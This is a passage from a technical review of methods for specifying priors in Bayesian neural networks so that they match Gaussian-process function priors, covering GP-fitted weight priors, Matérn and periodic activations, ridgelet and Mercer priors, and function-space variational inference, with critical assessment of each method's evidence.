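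The unfitted hierarchical prior probably does well because it lets the data determine the variances. Given a layer's N weights, the variance has an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters α + N/2 and β + ½Σw², where α and β are the prior's parameters. The unfitted prior has α = β = 1, but some layers of PreResNet-20 have 9,216 weights, so N/2 is 4,608 and the variance ends up close to the average squared weight. A fitted prior can move such a layer's variance far from that average only if its α or β is very large.

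On PreResNet-20, sharpening the posterior of the fixed Gaussian prior also helps more than fitting the Gaussian. The comparison doesn't include a sharpened posterior for the fitted priors, so it doesn't show whether fitting removes the cold posterior effect.

It is hard to tell from these results whether the gains come from matching a GP or just from choosing better variances, because the fixed Gaussian prior keeps a variance of 1 throughout. Tran and colleagues made one direct comparison, on a network with a single hidden layer and therefore four variances. They tried nine values of each, or 6,561 combinations, and picked the best by cross-validation. This took about three months of processor time and found slightly better settings than the GP match, which runs on a laptop in a reasonable time. The GP match therefore looks like a way to find sensible variances with much less computation,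 and the GP need not describe the data especially well.

They also used the fitted Gaussian for MAP estimation, where it amounts to weight decay with a different strength for each layer. The fitted prior did better than the fixed Gaussian on small classification datasets, but neither was clearly better on the convolutional networks.

### Corrupted images are not adversarial images

Tran and colleagues tested robustness on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images altered by 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths. PreResNet-20 with the fitted hierarchical prior was the most accurate at every strength, ahead of an ensemble of five ordinary networks.

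These corruptions don't depend on the model, whereas an attacker searches for the change that most harms a particular model. In Gal and Smith's digit experiment, an ordinary network withstood random noise far better than an attack of the same size. Good accuracy on corrupted images is therefore weak evidence of adversarial robustness.

### Error bounds for finite networks

A critic only estimates the remaining mismatch. In *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes*, Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2024) instead calculate a guaranteed bound on the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the square root of the average squared distance moved.

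The method goes through the network one layer at a time. With Gaussian weights, the first layer's weighted sums are Gaussian. The method replaces this Gaussian with a grid of points, each carrying some probability, and applies the nonlinearity to every point. The next layer's random weights turn each point into a Gaussian, so the result is a mixture of Gaussians. The method then merges similar components to keep the mixture small and continues to the next layer. Each replacement has a known error. Adding up these errors, after allowing for how much later layers can stretch them, bounds the distance between the real network and the final mixture.

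They fit the prior by minimising a weighted sum of this bound and the distance from the mixture to the target GP. The table shows the remaining mismatch for a tanh network with two hidden layers of 128 units. The mismatch is estimated from samples at 20 inputs and divided by the typical size of the outputs.

| Target lengthscale | Default prior | Tran and colleagues | Adams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
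| 1 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

Both methods improve on the default, and both do worse as the lengthscale gets shorter. A mismatch of 0.43 is as large as that of a function prior with the right shape but an amplitude 43% off. Some of the 0.43 is sampling error, since two finite sets of draws from the same distribution also differ.

Adams and colleagues attribute their lead to the 2-Wasserstein distance, which they say captures correlations where Tran's 1-Wasserstein distance captures only the mean. This explanation is doubtful, because the 1-Wasserstein distance is zero only when two distributions are identical, and the example with the critic |f| shows that it responds to a difference in spread alone. Adams and colleagues also let each weight have its own variance and score both methods on the distance that their own method minimises,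 and either choice could explain part of the lead.

The guarantees are often too loose to be useful. For one trained MNIST network with two hidden layers, the measured relative error of the mixture was about 0.001, but the proved bound was 0.45. For a similar FashionMNIST network, the bound was 1.45, which allows an error larger than the outputs themselves. A finer grid tightens the bound but takes more computation. Deeper networks loosen it because the method multiplies the norms of the layers, as the product bound on the Lipschitz constant does.

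### Learning the nonlinearity as well

The kernel of a wide network depends on both the nonlinearity h and the weight variances, so adjusting only the variances leaves much of the kernel fixed. Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2024) fit both h and the variances in *Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes*, the full version of *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*. They usually use a neural network with five hidden units for h, and its weights become part of ψ.

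They use a single wide hidden layer, so the outputs are close to jointly Gaussian and no critic is necessary. The squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians with mean zero and covariances A and B has an exact formula:

Tr(A + B − 2(A^½ B A^½)^½)

Here A is the GP's covariance at the measurement set, and B is the network's, estimated from 512 or 1,024 draws. When the GP had a Matérn kernel, a common alternative to the squared exponential that produces rougher draws, learning h alone gave poor matches. Learning h and the variances together gave much better matches than learning the variances alone.

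A better match to the GP did not lead to clearly better predictions. On a Boston house price dataset, the best version of the one-layer network had a test error of 2.835, against 2.840 for Tran's deeper network, and the spread across test splits was more than 0.8. However, the posterior of a shallow network with simple Gaussian priors is easier to sample. Sendera and colleagues also found that Tran's normalizing-flow priors became unstable in deeper networks and, with some nonlinearities, failed to fit the data.

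The modeller can also adjust the lengthscale after fitting. A hypernetwork takes the lengthscale as input and returns the matching variances and nonlinearity, so the modeller can choose the lengthscale that best explains the data. In a one-dimensional test, the chosen lengthscale was 1.65, close to the 1.84 chosen for the GP itself.

On a dataset of household electricity use with about two million rows, Sendera and colleagues set the lengthscale to a tenth of its best value and then to ten times it. The test error rose from 0.0549 to 0.0550 and 0.0560, respectively. This hundredfold range of lengthscales changed the error by only 2%, though they present the result as evidence that the prior matters. With this much data, the prior has little effect on ordinary test inputs. When they gave the prior less weight than Bayes' rule requires, the error changed more, falling to 0.0537, and they suggest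 that the GP may not suit this dataset.

### Correlations that independent weights cannot hold

Flam-Shepherd and colleagues found that the weights their hypernetwork produced had skewed, heavy-tailed distributions, and that neighbouring weights were correlated. They still used independent Gaussians, for simplicity. In *Empowering Bayesian Neural Networks with Functional Priors through Anchored Ensembling*, Ghorbanian, Casaprima and Olivier (2024) tested how much this simplification loses.

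They drew 100 functions from a GP and trained a separate network with 7,801 weights to reproduce each one. All the networks started from almost the same weights, because otherwise two networks could learn similar functions with their hidden units in a different order, and averages over their weights would be meaningless. Shorter lengthscales required larger weights. When the lengthscale fell from 0.8 to 0.05, the average variance of the weights rose from 0.0018 to 0.067. The variance also differed between layers, by a factor of about 14 for the shortest lengthscale.

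Ghorbanian and colleagues then went in the opposite direction, drawing new weights from simplified versions of this distribution and comparing the resulting functions with the original GP. An isotropic Gaussian centred on zero missed the upward trend built into the GP. Independent Gaussians with fitted means and a variance for each layer recovered the trend and, roughly, the differences in flexibility. But they failed on a target whose uncertainty was small near x = 0 and grew towards the edges, as did heavy-tailed independent weights. A Gaussian with the full correlation matrix came close. For this purpose, correlations between weights matter more than the shape of each weight's distribution.

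This is a problem for Tran's Gaussian and hierarchical priors, in which the weights are uncorrelated once the variances are fixed. Someone who wants a network to be certain near the data and uncertain elsewhere may not be able to express that with these priors.

The correlations are also difficult to estimate, because with 100 networks the estimated covariance is zero in all but 99 of the 7,801 directions in weight space. A Gaussian with this covariance would allow no movement in the other 7,702 directions. Ghorbanian and colleagues' final method pulls each network towards its own pre-trained weights while fitting it to the data, but it puts no penalty on movement in those 7,702 directions, so only the data and the starting point of training determine the weights in them.

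### Agreement at the measurement set

All the methods that compare distributions do so at a finite set of inputs. Sendera and colleagues fitted a prior on inputs between −3 and 3 and found that the match could fail outside that range. Building h from sines and cosines fixed this in their one-dimensional example.

The gaps between measurement points matter just as much for adversarial robustness. Tran's CIFAR-10 measurement sets contain only training images. Two random images are roughly ten times as far apart as an image and a copy of it altered by the usual attack, so the fit hardly tests how the function responds to small perturbations. For example, a squared-exponential GP with a suitable lengthscale can match the 0.99 correlation that the random ReLU network with 50 hidden layers has between inputs at right angles. But moving the input by 0.1 radians changes the GP's output only 7% as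 much as moving it by a right angle, compared with 42% for the network. A measurement set of widely spaced inputs would not reveal this difference.

Adding slightly perturbed copies of images to the measurement set would reveal the mismatch but might not remove it, because the simpler priors have few parameters to adjust. For example, in a wide, fully connected ReLU network without bias terms, fitting the layer variances can match the GP's amplitude but not its lengthscale. Fitting the variances also cannot remove the excess of nearly flat slopes in the two-weight network f(x) = w₂w₁x.

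### The choice of target

The lengthscale is also hard to interpret for images, because its effect depends on how the pixels are scaled. Tran and colleagues' target for CIFAR-10 has a typical lengthscale of 512, where the correlation at distance r is exp(−r²/ℓ²). They report standardising all input features. If this includes pixels, two random images are about 78 units apart, and their scores for a given class have a correlation of 0.98. A typical draw from this GP would then give the same class the highest score on most images, which is the fault they set out to remove. With raw pixel values from 0 to 255, the same lengthscale would make the scores for different images practically independent.

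Even when its units are known, pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity. Brightening every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the image more than six times as far as the usual attack does, but its label should clearly stay the same. A lengthscale short enough to let the label change between similar-looking objects would also let it change when the image is brightened.

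For image classifiers, matching the target GP perfectly would probably reduce accuracy. The network would then predict exactly as the GP does, and the best GP of Lee and colleagues reached only 55.7% on CIFAR-10. A GP with a squared-exponential kernel on pixels would probably do about as badly. PreResNet-20 reaches 88.2% with its fitted prior, so much of its accuracy must come from ways it differs from the target, such as its convolutional layers.

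Tran's algorithm would work with any target the modeller can sample from, and the authors say other priors may suit some applications better. But the modeller has to supply the target. For a robust image classifier, this would mean first constructing a distribution over functions that treats realistic images differently from the gaps between classes.

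## Deriving weight priors from a kernel

Some methods use a formula to calculate a weight prior from the desired kernel k, without a critic or matching loop. Most of them use the fact that a network with one hidden layer and fixed hidden weights has the kernel h(x)ᵀ Σ h(x′), where h(x) is the vector of hidden unit outputs and Σ is the covariance of the output weights. To get k, we can change the nonlinearity, the distribution of the hidden weights, or Σ.

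### A nonlinearity for the Matérn kernel

In Neal's wide limit, the kernel is an average of h(a + u·x) h(a + u·x′) over the hidden weights, and it is hard to find an h that gives the desired kernel. *Stationary Activations for Uncertainty Calibration in Deep Learning* (Meronen, Irwanto and Solin, 2020) solves this problem for the Matérn family. These kernels have a lengthscale ℓ and a parameter ν that sets how smooth the draws are, and they approach the squared exponential as ν grows.

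Suppose there is one input, every input weight is +1 or −1, and the offsets are spread evenly along the whole line. The average is then the overlap between h and a copy of h shifted by x − x′. The Fourier transform of this overlap is the squared magnitude of the Fourier transform of h, so we need an h whose squared transform equals the transform of the kernel. For a Matérn kernel, that transform is proportional to

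(λ² + ω²)^(−(ν+1/2)) = (λ + iω)^(−(ν+1/2)) (λ − iω)^(−(ν+1/2)), with λ = √(2ν)/ℓ

Transforming the first factor back gives the nonlinearity:

h(z) ∝ z^(ν−1/2) e^(−λz) for z > 0, and h(z) = 0 otherwise

With ν = 1/2, for example, h jumps to 1 at zero and then decays as e^(−z/ℓ). The overlap between h and a copy shifted by r is proportional to e^(−r/ℓ), which is the Matérn kernel for ν = 1/2.

A proper prior can't spread the offsets evenly over an infinite line. With Gaussian offsets, the prior variance of the function shrinks with distance from the origin. If the offsets have standard deviation 5 and ℓ = 1, Meronen and colleagues' formula gives a variance at x = 10 that is 14% of the variance at zero. A regression model with this prior would assign high probability to functions that are nearly flat far from the origin.

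The distribution of the input weights also affects the correlation. For ν = 1/2, the correlation between outputs at points three lengthscales apart rises from 0.05 to 0.24 if the weights are standard normal instead of ±1. With two inputs and weights of ±1, half of the hidden units don't respond when both inputs rise by the same amount, so the correlation in that direction never falls below one half. The exact match therefore holds only for a single input.

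In their image experiment, Meronen and colleagues added one fully connected layer near the output of a pretrained convolutional network and trained it on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Switching that layer from ReLU to a Matérn nonlinearity with ν = 5/2 left accuracy at 97% and lowered the average negative log-probability of the correct class from 0.18 to 0.11. The Matérn network's predictions were also more uncertain for images from the five unfamiliar classes, whereas the ReLU network's uncertainty did not distinguish familiar classes from unfamiliar ones. These gains are useful, but the lengthscale here describes distances between learned features. If a small change to the pixels moves the features a long way, this prior does not prevent the label from changing.

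### Periodic units

*Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity* (2021) shows that periodic nonlinearities make the function prior stationary, meaning that it stays the same when all the inputs shift together. The standard nonlinearities all give non-stationary priors.

The calculation is short for h(z) = √2 cos z with offsets uniform between 0 and 2π. Averaging over the offset leaves

k(x, x′) = σ² E[cos(u·(x − x′))]

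where σ² is the total variance of the output weights. The kernel is therefore the Fourier transform of the distribution of the input weights u. If each input weight is normal with standard deviation s, the kernel is squared exponential with lengthscale ℓ = 1/s. If u has a multivariate Student-t distribution with 2ν degrees of freedom, the kernel is Matérn.

Here a weight prior encodes a lengthscale easily. To get ℓ = 2, a modeller gives every input weight a standard deviation of 0.5, regardless of the number of inputs, and sets the amplitude separately through the output weights. The covariance is exact even in a narrow network, although the distribution needs many hidden units to become Gaussian. For a single draw of the hidden weights, the kernel differs from the target by order 1/√M, where M is the number of hidden units, and this error doesn't grow with the number of inputs.

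*From Shallow Bayesian Neural Networks to Gaussian Processes* (2026) extends the range of kernels by applying several nonlinearities to the same hidden units, each with its own independent output weights. In the wide limit, the kernel is a weighted sum of the kernels for each nonlinearity. But formulas of this kind apply only to networks with one hidden layer, and they exist for only a few kernels. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* gives this second limit as its reason for learning the nonlinearity instead.

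### Bumps placed at random

*Towards Expressive Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Coker, Pradier and Doshi-Velez, 2019) starts from a different problem with Gaussian weights. A bump-shaped hidden unit with one input is centred where a + ux = 0, at x = −a/u. If a and u are both standard normal, half of the centres lie between −1 and 1, and only 6% lie outside the range −10 to 10. Functions therefore vary a lot near the origin and very little elsewhere.

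Their solution is to put the prior on the centres c. A Poisson process scatters the centres over a region with an average of λ per unit length, so the number of hidden units is also random. The network is

f(x) = b + Σⱼ vⱼ exp(−½ s² (x − cⱼ)²)

(The paper omits the ½ from this formula, but its covariance requires it.) Away from the edges of the region, the covariance is squared exponential with ℓ = √2/s, plus the variance of b. Adding more bumps per unit length would normally raise the amplitude, so Coker and colleagues make the bumps narrower at the same rate, setting s = s₀λ. The amplitude then doesn't depend on λ, and doubling λ halves the lengthscale. They also prove that, with constant λ, the predictions converge to the true function as the number of observations grows.

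This result holds for networks of finite width, but only for the covariance. With s₀ = 1, about 2% of inputs have no centre within a distance of 2/s, and the function is almost flat at those inputs, whereas a GP draw rarely would be.

The lengthscale can be long in one part of the input space and short in another, because λ can vary with location. The modeller can specify this variation, or put a further prior on it and learn it from data. A robust classifier needs a lengthscale that varies, and none of the other methods here offers this directly.

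The obstacle is that the number of bumps grows exponentially with the input dimension. In d dimensions, keeping the amplitude fixed requires s^d to be proportional to λ. With s₀ = 1, covering a region five lengthscales wide takes about 7 bumps in one input dimension, 50 in two and 300 million in ten.

### Trace-class priors

Trace-class priors deal with a different side effect of width. Under Neal's scaling, every output weight shrinks towards zero as the network widens, so no single hidden unit matters. *Partial Trace-Class Bayesian Neural Networks* uses a prior by Sell and Singh that numbers the units in each layer and gives later units smaller weights. Beyond the first layer, the weight from unit j to unit i has variance

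σ² / (ij)^α, with α > 1

Because α is greater than 1, the variances add up to a finite total even with infinitely many units, and the early units keep weights of ordinary size. With one hidden layer, α = 2 and weights small enough for tanh to be nearly linear, the first unit accounts for about 92% of the output variance. The ordering also means that swapping two units changes the prior density, which reduces the number of equivalent peaks in the posterior.

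The paper uses this ordering to save computation. In one version, only the weights joining a trained network's most important units get a posterior distribution, and the rest stay as ordinary weights. In tests on a sine curve with 100 data points, the networks had two hidden layers of 50 units and only 13 or 46 Bayesian weights. The paper reports uncertainty comparable to that of a fully Bayesian network.

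A trace-class prior has no parameter that corresponds to a lengthscale. Its parameter α controls how many units matter, and a modeller who wants a particular kernel would still have to find the α and σ that come closest to it.

### The ridgelet prior

Matsubara, Oates and Briol (2020), in *The Ridgelet Prior*, keep the nonlinearity and choose the covariance of the output weights. They use the ridgelet transform, which calculates how much each possible hidden unit should contribute in order to build a given function f:

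R[f](u, a) = ∫ ψ(a + u·x) f(x) dx

Here ψ is a partner function for the nonlinearity h, with a known formula for tanh, ReLU and several others. Adding up all possible units with these contributions gives back the original function:

f(x) = ∫∫ h(a + u·x) R[f](u, a) du da

To turn this into a finite network, Matsubara and colleagues replace the first integral with a sum over G grid points in the input region and the second with a sum over M random hidden units. Each output weight is then a weighted sum of the values of f at the grid points, so the vector of output weights is v = Ψf for a known matrix Ψ. If f is a draw from a GP with covariance matrix K on the grid, v is Gaussian with covariance ΨKΨᵀ.

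The prior therefore draws the hidden weights from independent Gaussians, then draws the output weights from N(0, ΨKΨᵀ). The output weights are correlated, and the correlations depend on the hidden weights. Finding these correlations doesn't require training a network, unlike in the method of Ghorbanian and colleagues.

Their main theorem bounds the root-mean-square difference between a GP draw and the network built from it, anywhere in a bounded region. With σ_u and σ_a for the standard deviations of the input weights and hidden offsets, and leaving out a term for the probability that the bound fails, it is proportional to

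1/σ_u + σ_u^d(σ_u + 1)/σ_a + σ_a σ_u^d(σ_u + 1)/G^(1/d) + σ_a σ_u^(d+1)/√M

The result covers nearly any GP whose mean and kernel are continuously differentiable. We can make the bound as small as we like, but only with very large networks. With one input, halving every term requires twice the σ_u, 8 times the σ_a, 64 times as many grid points and about 4,000 times as many hidden units. With two inputs, the numbers of grid points and hidden units must each grow about 65,000-fold. The bound is probably pessimistic. When Matsubara and colleagues held σ_u and σ_a fixed, the error fell roughly as 1/√M, so halving it took four times as many hidden units.

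The grid is a harder limit, because even two grid points per pixel would require 2⁷⁸⁴ points (about 10²³⁶) for an MNIST image. Evaluating the prior density also takes time proportional to the cube of the width, though drawing from the prior takes time proportional to the width.

Draws from a network with 3,000 hidden units were almost indistinguishable from those of a squared-exponential GP with one input. Matsubara and colleagues then used a periodic kernel to predict atmospheric carbon dioxide up to 23 months ahead from 43 months of data. With 500 hidden units, the network's posterior matched the GP's more closely than did the posterior of a network with independent Gaussian weights. But the comparison may be unfair to the independent prior. Its output weights seem to have a standard deviation of 0.1/√M, where M is the number of hidden units, and tanh never exceeds 1, so its functions would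 typically be no larger than 0.1 on data with a spread of 1.

A test with two inputs compared the priors on filling in the missing centre of an image. The independent prior produced a nearly constant patch. The ridgelet prior produced a patch resembling the original, helped by a kernel whose period matched the pattern in the image.

Depth makes the approximation worse. With 10,000 units per layer, the match to the GP was best with one hidden layer and declined as more layers were added, up to five, probably because each layer adds its own approximation error.

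### The Mercer prior

Alberts and Bilionis put the preference for certain functions directly into the density of the weights. A Gaussian vector f with covariance matrix K has a density proportional to exp(−½ fᵀK⁻¹f). For a whole function, the counterpart of K is the operator S, defined by

(Sf)(x) = ∫ k(x, t) f(t) dt

By analogy, the density of f should be proportional to exp(−½⟨f, S⁻¹f⟩), where ⟨f, g⟩ is the integral of f times g. This is only a formal expression, since functions form an infinite-dimensional space with no ordinary notion of volume. Alberts and Bilionis make it finite-dimensional by substituting the network f_w for f and treating the result as a density over the weights:

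p(w) ∝ exp(−½⟨f_w, S⁻¹f_w⟩)

To calculate the exponent, they use the eigenfunctions of S, which are functions φₙ that S merely multiplies by a number λₙ. This gives

⟨f, S⁻¹f⟩ = Σₙ ⟨f, φₙ⟩² / λₙ

The eigenvalues of a smooth kernel fall quickly as φₙ oscillates faster, so the prior heavily penalises rapid oscillation in f. For Brownian motion on [0, 1], where k(s, t) = min(s, t), the sum equals the integral of the squared slope, ∫ f′(t)² dt. Unlike weight decay, this penalty depends only on the function the network computes.

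Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics samples the weights by repeatedly moving them a short way up the gradient of log p(w) and adding random noise. The gradient can be a random estimate, provided it is right on average. At each step, the sampler picks some of the eigenfunctions at random and estimates each ⟨f_w, φₙ⟩ by averaging over random inputs. It makes each estimate twice, with separate inputs, and multiplies the two, because squaring a single noisy estimate would give too large a value on average.

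Each step takes computation proportional to the number of weights, much less than the cubic computation the ridgelet density requires. But successive samples are similar, so the sampler needs many steps to produce an independent one. In the paper's high-compute scenario, one independent sample of 2,500 weights takes 10,000 steps and about 2.5 × 10¹³ operations.

The modeller also needs to know the kernel's eigenfunctions. Alberts and Bilionis could not get a good approximation to the squared exponential, the most common kernel, because the calculations became unstable after about 100 terms. They instead recommend using kernels built from the Laplacian, whose eigenfunctions are sine waves, or choosing the eigenfunctions and eigenvalues by hand.

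### The Brownian motion test and the applications

In the main test, Alberts and Bilionis sampled 100,000 networks with 1,000 hidden units from the Mercer prior for Brownian motion, using the first 1,000 eigenfunctions. The draws look convincing, but the covariance error reached 0.43 at the point where the true variance is 1. They describe this as a discrepancy of less than 5%, although it is 43% of the true value. For the Brownian bridge, which must return to zero at the end, the largest error was 0.024, about 10% of the peak variance.

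They also compared the distribution of outputs at individual inputs with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which the networks mostly passed except near zero. The test is not very sensitive to errors in variance. Changing a normal variable's variance by 43% shifts its cumulative distribution by at most 4 to 7 percentage points. With 500 draws from each distribution, the test rejects only when the difference exceeds about 9 points. Making the network wider than 1,000 units brought little further improvement, and adding layers made the match worse.

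The three applications all have a single input. One models the acceleration of a motorcycle helmet in a crash, using one network for the average and another for the noise level. The posterior follows both. Another infers the heat conductivity of spacecraft insulation from 51 temperature measurements, and its estimates agree with published values except at high temperatures.

The remaining application predicts the carbon dioxide data with a hand-made periodic kernel. The Mercer network continues the yearly cycle, and a network with independent Gaussian weights does not. But the Mercer network had one layer of 1,500 units on top of sine and cosine inputs, while the Gaussian network had three layers of 64 units, so the architecture could explain the difference. Also, the kernel's eigenvalue for the yearly cycle, as printed, is exp(−2(π/0.18)²), or about 10⁻²⁶⁵, which would practically rule out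 a yearly cycle. Either the formula contains a mistake or the cycle in the predictions doesn't come from the prior.

### Does the Mercer density exist?

If the network is a weighted sum of the eigenfunctions, the Mercer prior makes the weights independent normals with variances λₙ, which is exactly right. When the map from weights to functions is nonlinear, the density also needs Wolpert's volume correction. Alberts and Bilionis omit it, so functions that more weight settings produce get more probability than the GP gives them.

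A worse problem is that the total probability can be infinite. Take the two-weight network f(x) = w₂w₁x with the Brownian motion kernel, for which the penalty is the squared slope. Integrating over w₂ first gives

∫∫ exp(−½ w₁²w₂²) dw₂ dw₁ = √(2π) ∫ dw₁/|w₁| = ∞

so no constant can make this density integrate to 1.

The sigmoid networks in the paper have the same problem if their weights and offsets are unrestricted. When a hidden unit's offset is −20, its output is typically around 2 × 10⁻⁹, so its output weight can be anywhere from −10 million to 10 million with almost no effect on the function. Each further reduction of the offset by 1 widens this range by a factor of e. An infinite volume of weight settings therefore gives practically the same function and prior density. The likelihood is also practically the same for all these settings, so the posterior has an infinite integral too.

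Alberts and Bilionis call their formula a "proper probability density function" without showing that its integral is finite, and they don't discuss weight symmetries. If the integral is infinite, the sampler has no distribution to converge to, and its output depends on where it starts and how long it runs. They do acknowledge that convergence to the target GP is unproved.

Multiplying the density by a broad Gaussian over the weights would make the integral finite, but the function prior would then depend on the Gaussian's width. Limiting the weights to a fixed range has a similar effect. If both weights in the two-weight network must lie between −10 and 10, the ratio of the density at a slope of 0.01 to that at a slope of 1 is twice what the GP specifies.

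Keeping only some of the eigenfunctions adds to the problem. Terms with small λₙ contribute little to the kernel, but they are the largest terms in the penalty, which divides by λₙ. In the helmet example, the penalty multiplies the square of the 100th coefficient by about 10¹⁰ and omits the 101st. With 100 eigenfunctions and 1,500 hidden units, at least 1,400 directions in the space of output weights have no penalty. The truncated prior does not constrain the fine-scale variation that an attacker could exploit.

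The Brownian motion experiments suggest that the sampler doesn't explore this freedom. The density used only 20 eigenfunctions, so it didn't penalise faster oscillations. The draws should therefore have been extremely jagged, but they were smoother than Brownian motion. The architecture and the sampler's limited movement probably kept the functions smooth, with little contribution from the density.

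### What a modeller can specify today

The table compares the methods that start from a kernel.

| Method | Kernels | Number of inputs | Depth | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn nonlinearity | Matérn | One, for an exact match | One wide hidden layer | Variance shrinks away from the origin |
| Periodic units | Stationary, if the input weights' distribution is known | Any | One hidden layer | Same lengthscale everywhere |
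| Poisson bumps | Squared exponential, with a lengthscale that can vary | A few | One hidden layer | Number of bumps |
| Ridgelet prior | Continuously differentiable | Tested with one and two | Proved for one hidden layer, worse with more | Grid size and width |
| Mercer prior | Known eigenfunctions | Tested with one | Worse with more than one hidden layer | Density may not integrate |

The problem of relating weight priors to the functions they produce is largely solved for networks with one or two inputs and a single hidden layer. A modeller can choose a lengthscale, an amplitude or a period and calculate a weight prior that produces it. The ridgelet prior is proven to work for the widest range of kernels, but periodic units are much simpler when the kernel is stationary.

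For images, only periodic units remain practical, and they can encode a lengthscale only in terms of pixel distance. The variable lengthscale of the Poisson bumps is closer to what a robust classifier needs, but that method is impractical even with ten inputs. None of these methods has a proof for deep networks, and the match to the kernel got worse in both papers that tried extra layers.

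## Placing the preference on outputs or in the architecture

A modeller can also define the preference directly on the network's outputs and train the network to satisfy it, or design the architecture so that it can't compute the unwanted functions. Neither approach needs a hand-designed weight prior, but each has a drawback.

### Comparing outputs during training

Variational inference, the method Blaas and Roberts used, fits a simple distribution q over the weights by maximising

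E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

The first term rewards fit to the data, and the second penalises divergence from the weight prior. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, replace the second term with a divergence between distributions over functions:

E_q[log p(D | f)] − KL(q(f) ‖ p(f))

Here q(f) is the distribution over functions obtained by drawing weights from q. The prior p(f) can be a GP or any other distribution the modeller can sample from, such as one over step functions. The weights are still random, but they no longer have a prior of their own.

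Sun and colleagues prove that this divergence equals the supremum, over all finite measurement sets, of the divergence between the outputs at those inputs. Searching every set is impossible, so they tried using an adversary to find the set with the largest divergence. It tended to pick inputs near the training data, which left the function unconstrained elsewhere. At each step, their final method instead uses a batch of training inputs plus random inputs from the region where predictions matter. Because a finite set underestimates the divergence, they also give this term extra weight. On their largest dataset, with 500 training inputs per step, its weight is nearly 400 times its weight in the exact objective.

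In one test, a ReLU network was trained on 20 noisy points from a sine wave, with a periodic GP as the prior. The network continued the wave beyond the data much as the GP did, although nothing in its architecture is periodic. With a Gaussian weight prior, the same network did not even fit the points.

A prior on functions, unlike a weight prior, stays the same when the network grows. Sun and colleagues compared the two on a set of repeated-decision problems, measuring the total shortfall in reward as a percentage of the shortfall from choosing at random. Widening the hidden layer from 50 to 500 units raised the shortfall from 53% to 66% with a weight prior, but it stayed at about 42% with a function prior.

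The gains on ordinary regression were uneven. With one hidden layer of 100 units, the test error on a dataset of 241,600 rows fell from 21.9 to 19.5, but on a protein dataset it was 4.33 with either prior.

### Why the divergence can be infinite

Sun and colleagues warned that the divergence between the two distributions might be infinite. *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* (Burt, Ober and colleagues, 2020) proved that it is infinite for nearly every network when the prior is a GP with infinitely many features, such as one with a squared-exponential kernel.

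KL(q ‖ p) is infinite whenever q gives positive probability to a set of functions that has probability zero under p. Take the model f(x) = wx and the inputs 1 and 2. Every function it can compute satisfies f(2) = 2f(1), but a draw from the GP does so with probability zero. Likewise, the outputs of a network with k weights at k + 1 inputs lie on a surface with at most k dimensions, which has no volume in k + 1 dimensions. The GP spreads its probability over the whole space, so it gives the surface probability zero.

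Since the divergence is infinite for every choice of q, it can't show that one network is closer to the GP than another. Burt and colleagues stress that networks can still approximate GPs well. The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem. It measures how far the outputs have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it can be small even when the two have no functions in common.

Two Bayesian neural networks can also have an infinite divergence between their distributions over functions. With probability one, a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer of k units computes a function with exactly k corners, so a network with a different number of units almost never computes the same function. If the networks share an architecture, the divergence between their distributions over functions is no larger than the divergence between their distributions over weights. It can be smaller,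 because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function.

With a finite measurement set the estimate is usually finite, so training can proceed. Burt and colleagues tested this training on linear regression with fixed features, where the exact posterior is known. They fitted 20 weights using measurement sets of 10 inputs. If the set never changes, the prior affects only the 10 directions in weight space that alter the outputs at those inputs, and the average prediction in the other directions follows the data alone. Drawing a new set at each step improved the approximation, but it still overfitted. This is a serious weakness for robustness, since an attacker can look for inputs that the measurement set missed.

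### Repairing the divergence

*Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the KL divergence finite by using a prior over functions that is induced by a prior on the same network's weights. The modeller still has to choose a weight prior, which was the original problem. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) replaces the KL divergence with a Wasserstein distance. This allows a GP prior, but the method replaces the Bayesian neural network with a GP whose mean is an ordinary neural network.

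Cinquin and Bamler (2024), in *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*, keep both the GP prior and the random weights. They approximate the network as linear in its weights around their mean, while leaving it nonlinear in its input. Gaussian weights then give Gaussian outputs. At M measurement points, let the network's outputs have mean m₁ and covariance A, and the GP's have mean m₂ and covariance B. Adding γM to every diagonal entry of both covariance matrices gives A′ and B′, and the regularised divergence is estimated by

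½ [(m₁ − m₂)ᵀ B′⁻¹ (m₁ − m₂) + Tr(B′⁻¹A′) − M − log det(B′⁻¹A′)]

This is the ordinary KL divergence between two Gaussians after adding a little independent noise to each. If the GP has variance 1 in a direction in which the network can't vary at all, the ordinary divergence is infinite. With the added noise, M = 100 and the paper's γ of 10⁻¹⁰, this direction adds only about 8.7, so the other terms can still be used to tell better networks from worse ones. A larger γ makes the calculation more stable but weakens the prior.

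On 11 regression datasets, the method had the best average rank among the Bayesian networks tested. In another test, it inferred ocean currents from 20 velocity measurements, using a kernel based on fluid physics. Its squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.034 for a method whose prior came from the network's weights. The GP alone had a lower error than either, at 0.013. When the kernel describes the problem well and the dataset is small, using the GP itself is simpler and more accurate.

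The choice of measurement points made a large difference on images. Cinquin and Bamler trained a network on FashionMNIST and tested how well its uncertainty separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Detection accuracy was 85% when the measurement points were random noise and 99.7% when they were handwritten Japanese characters. Classification accuracy was 91% either way. The prior is evidently more useful when the modeller can guess what kind of unfamiliar input the network will receive.

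A function-space Laplace method avoids the KL divergence. It looks for the weights that maximise

log p(D | w) − ½ (f_w − μ)ᵀ K⁻¹ (f_w − μ)

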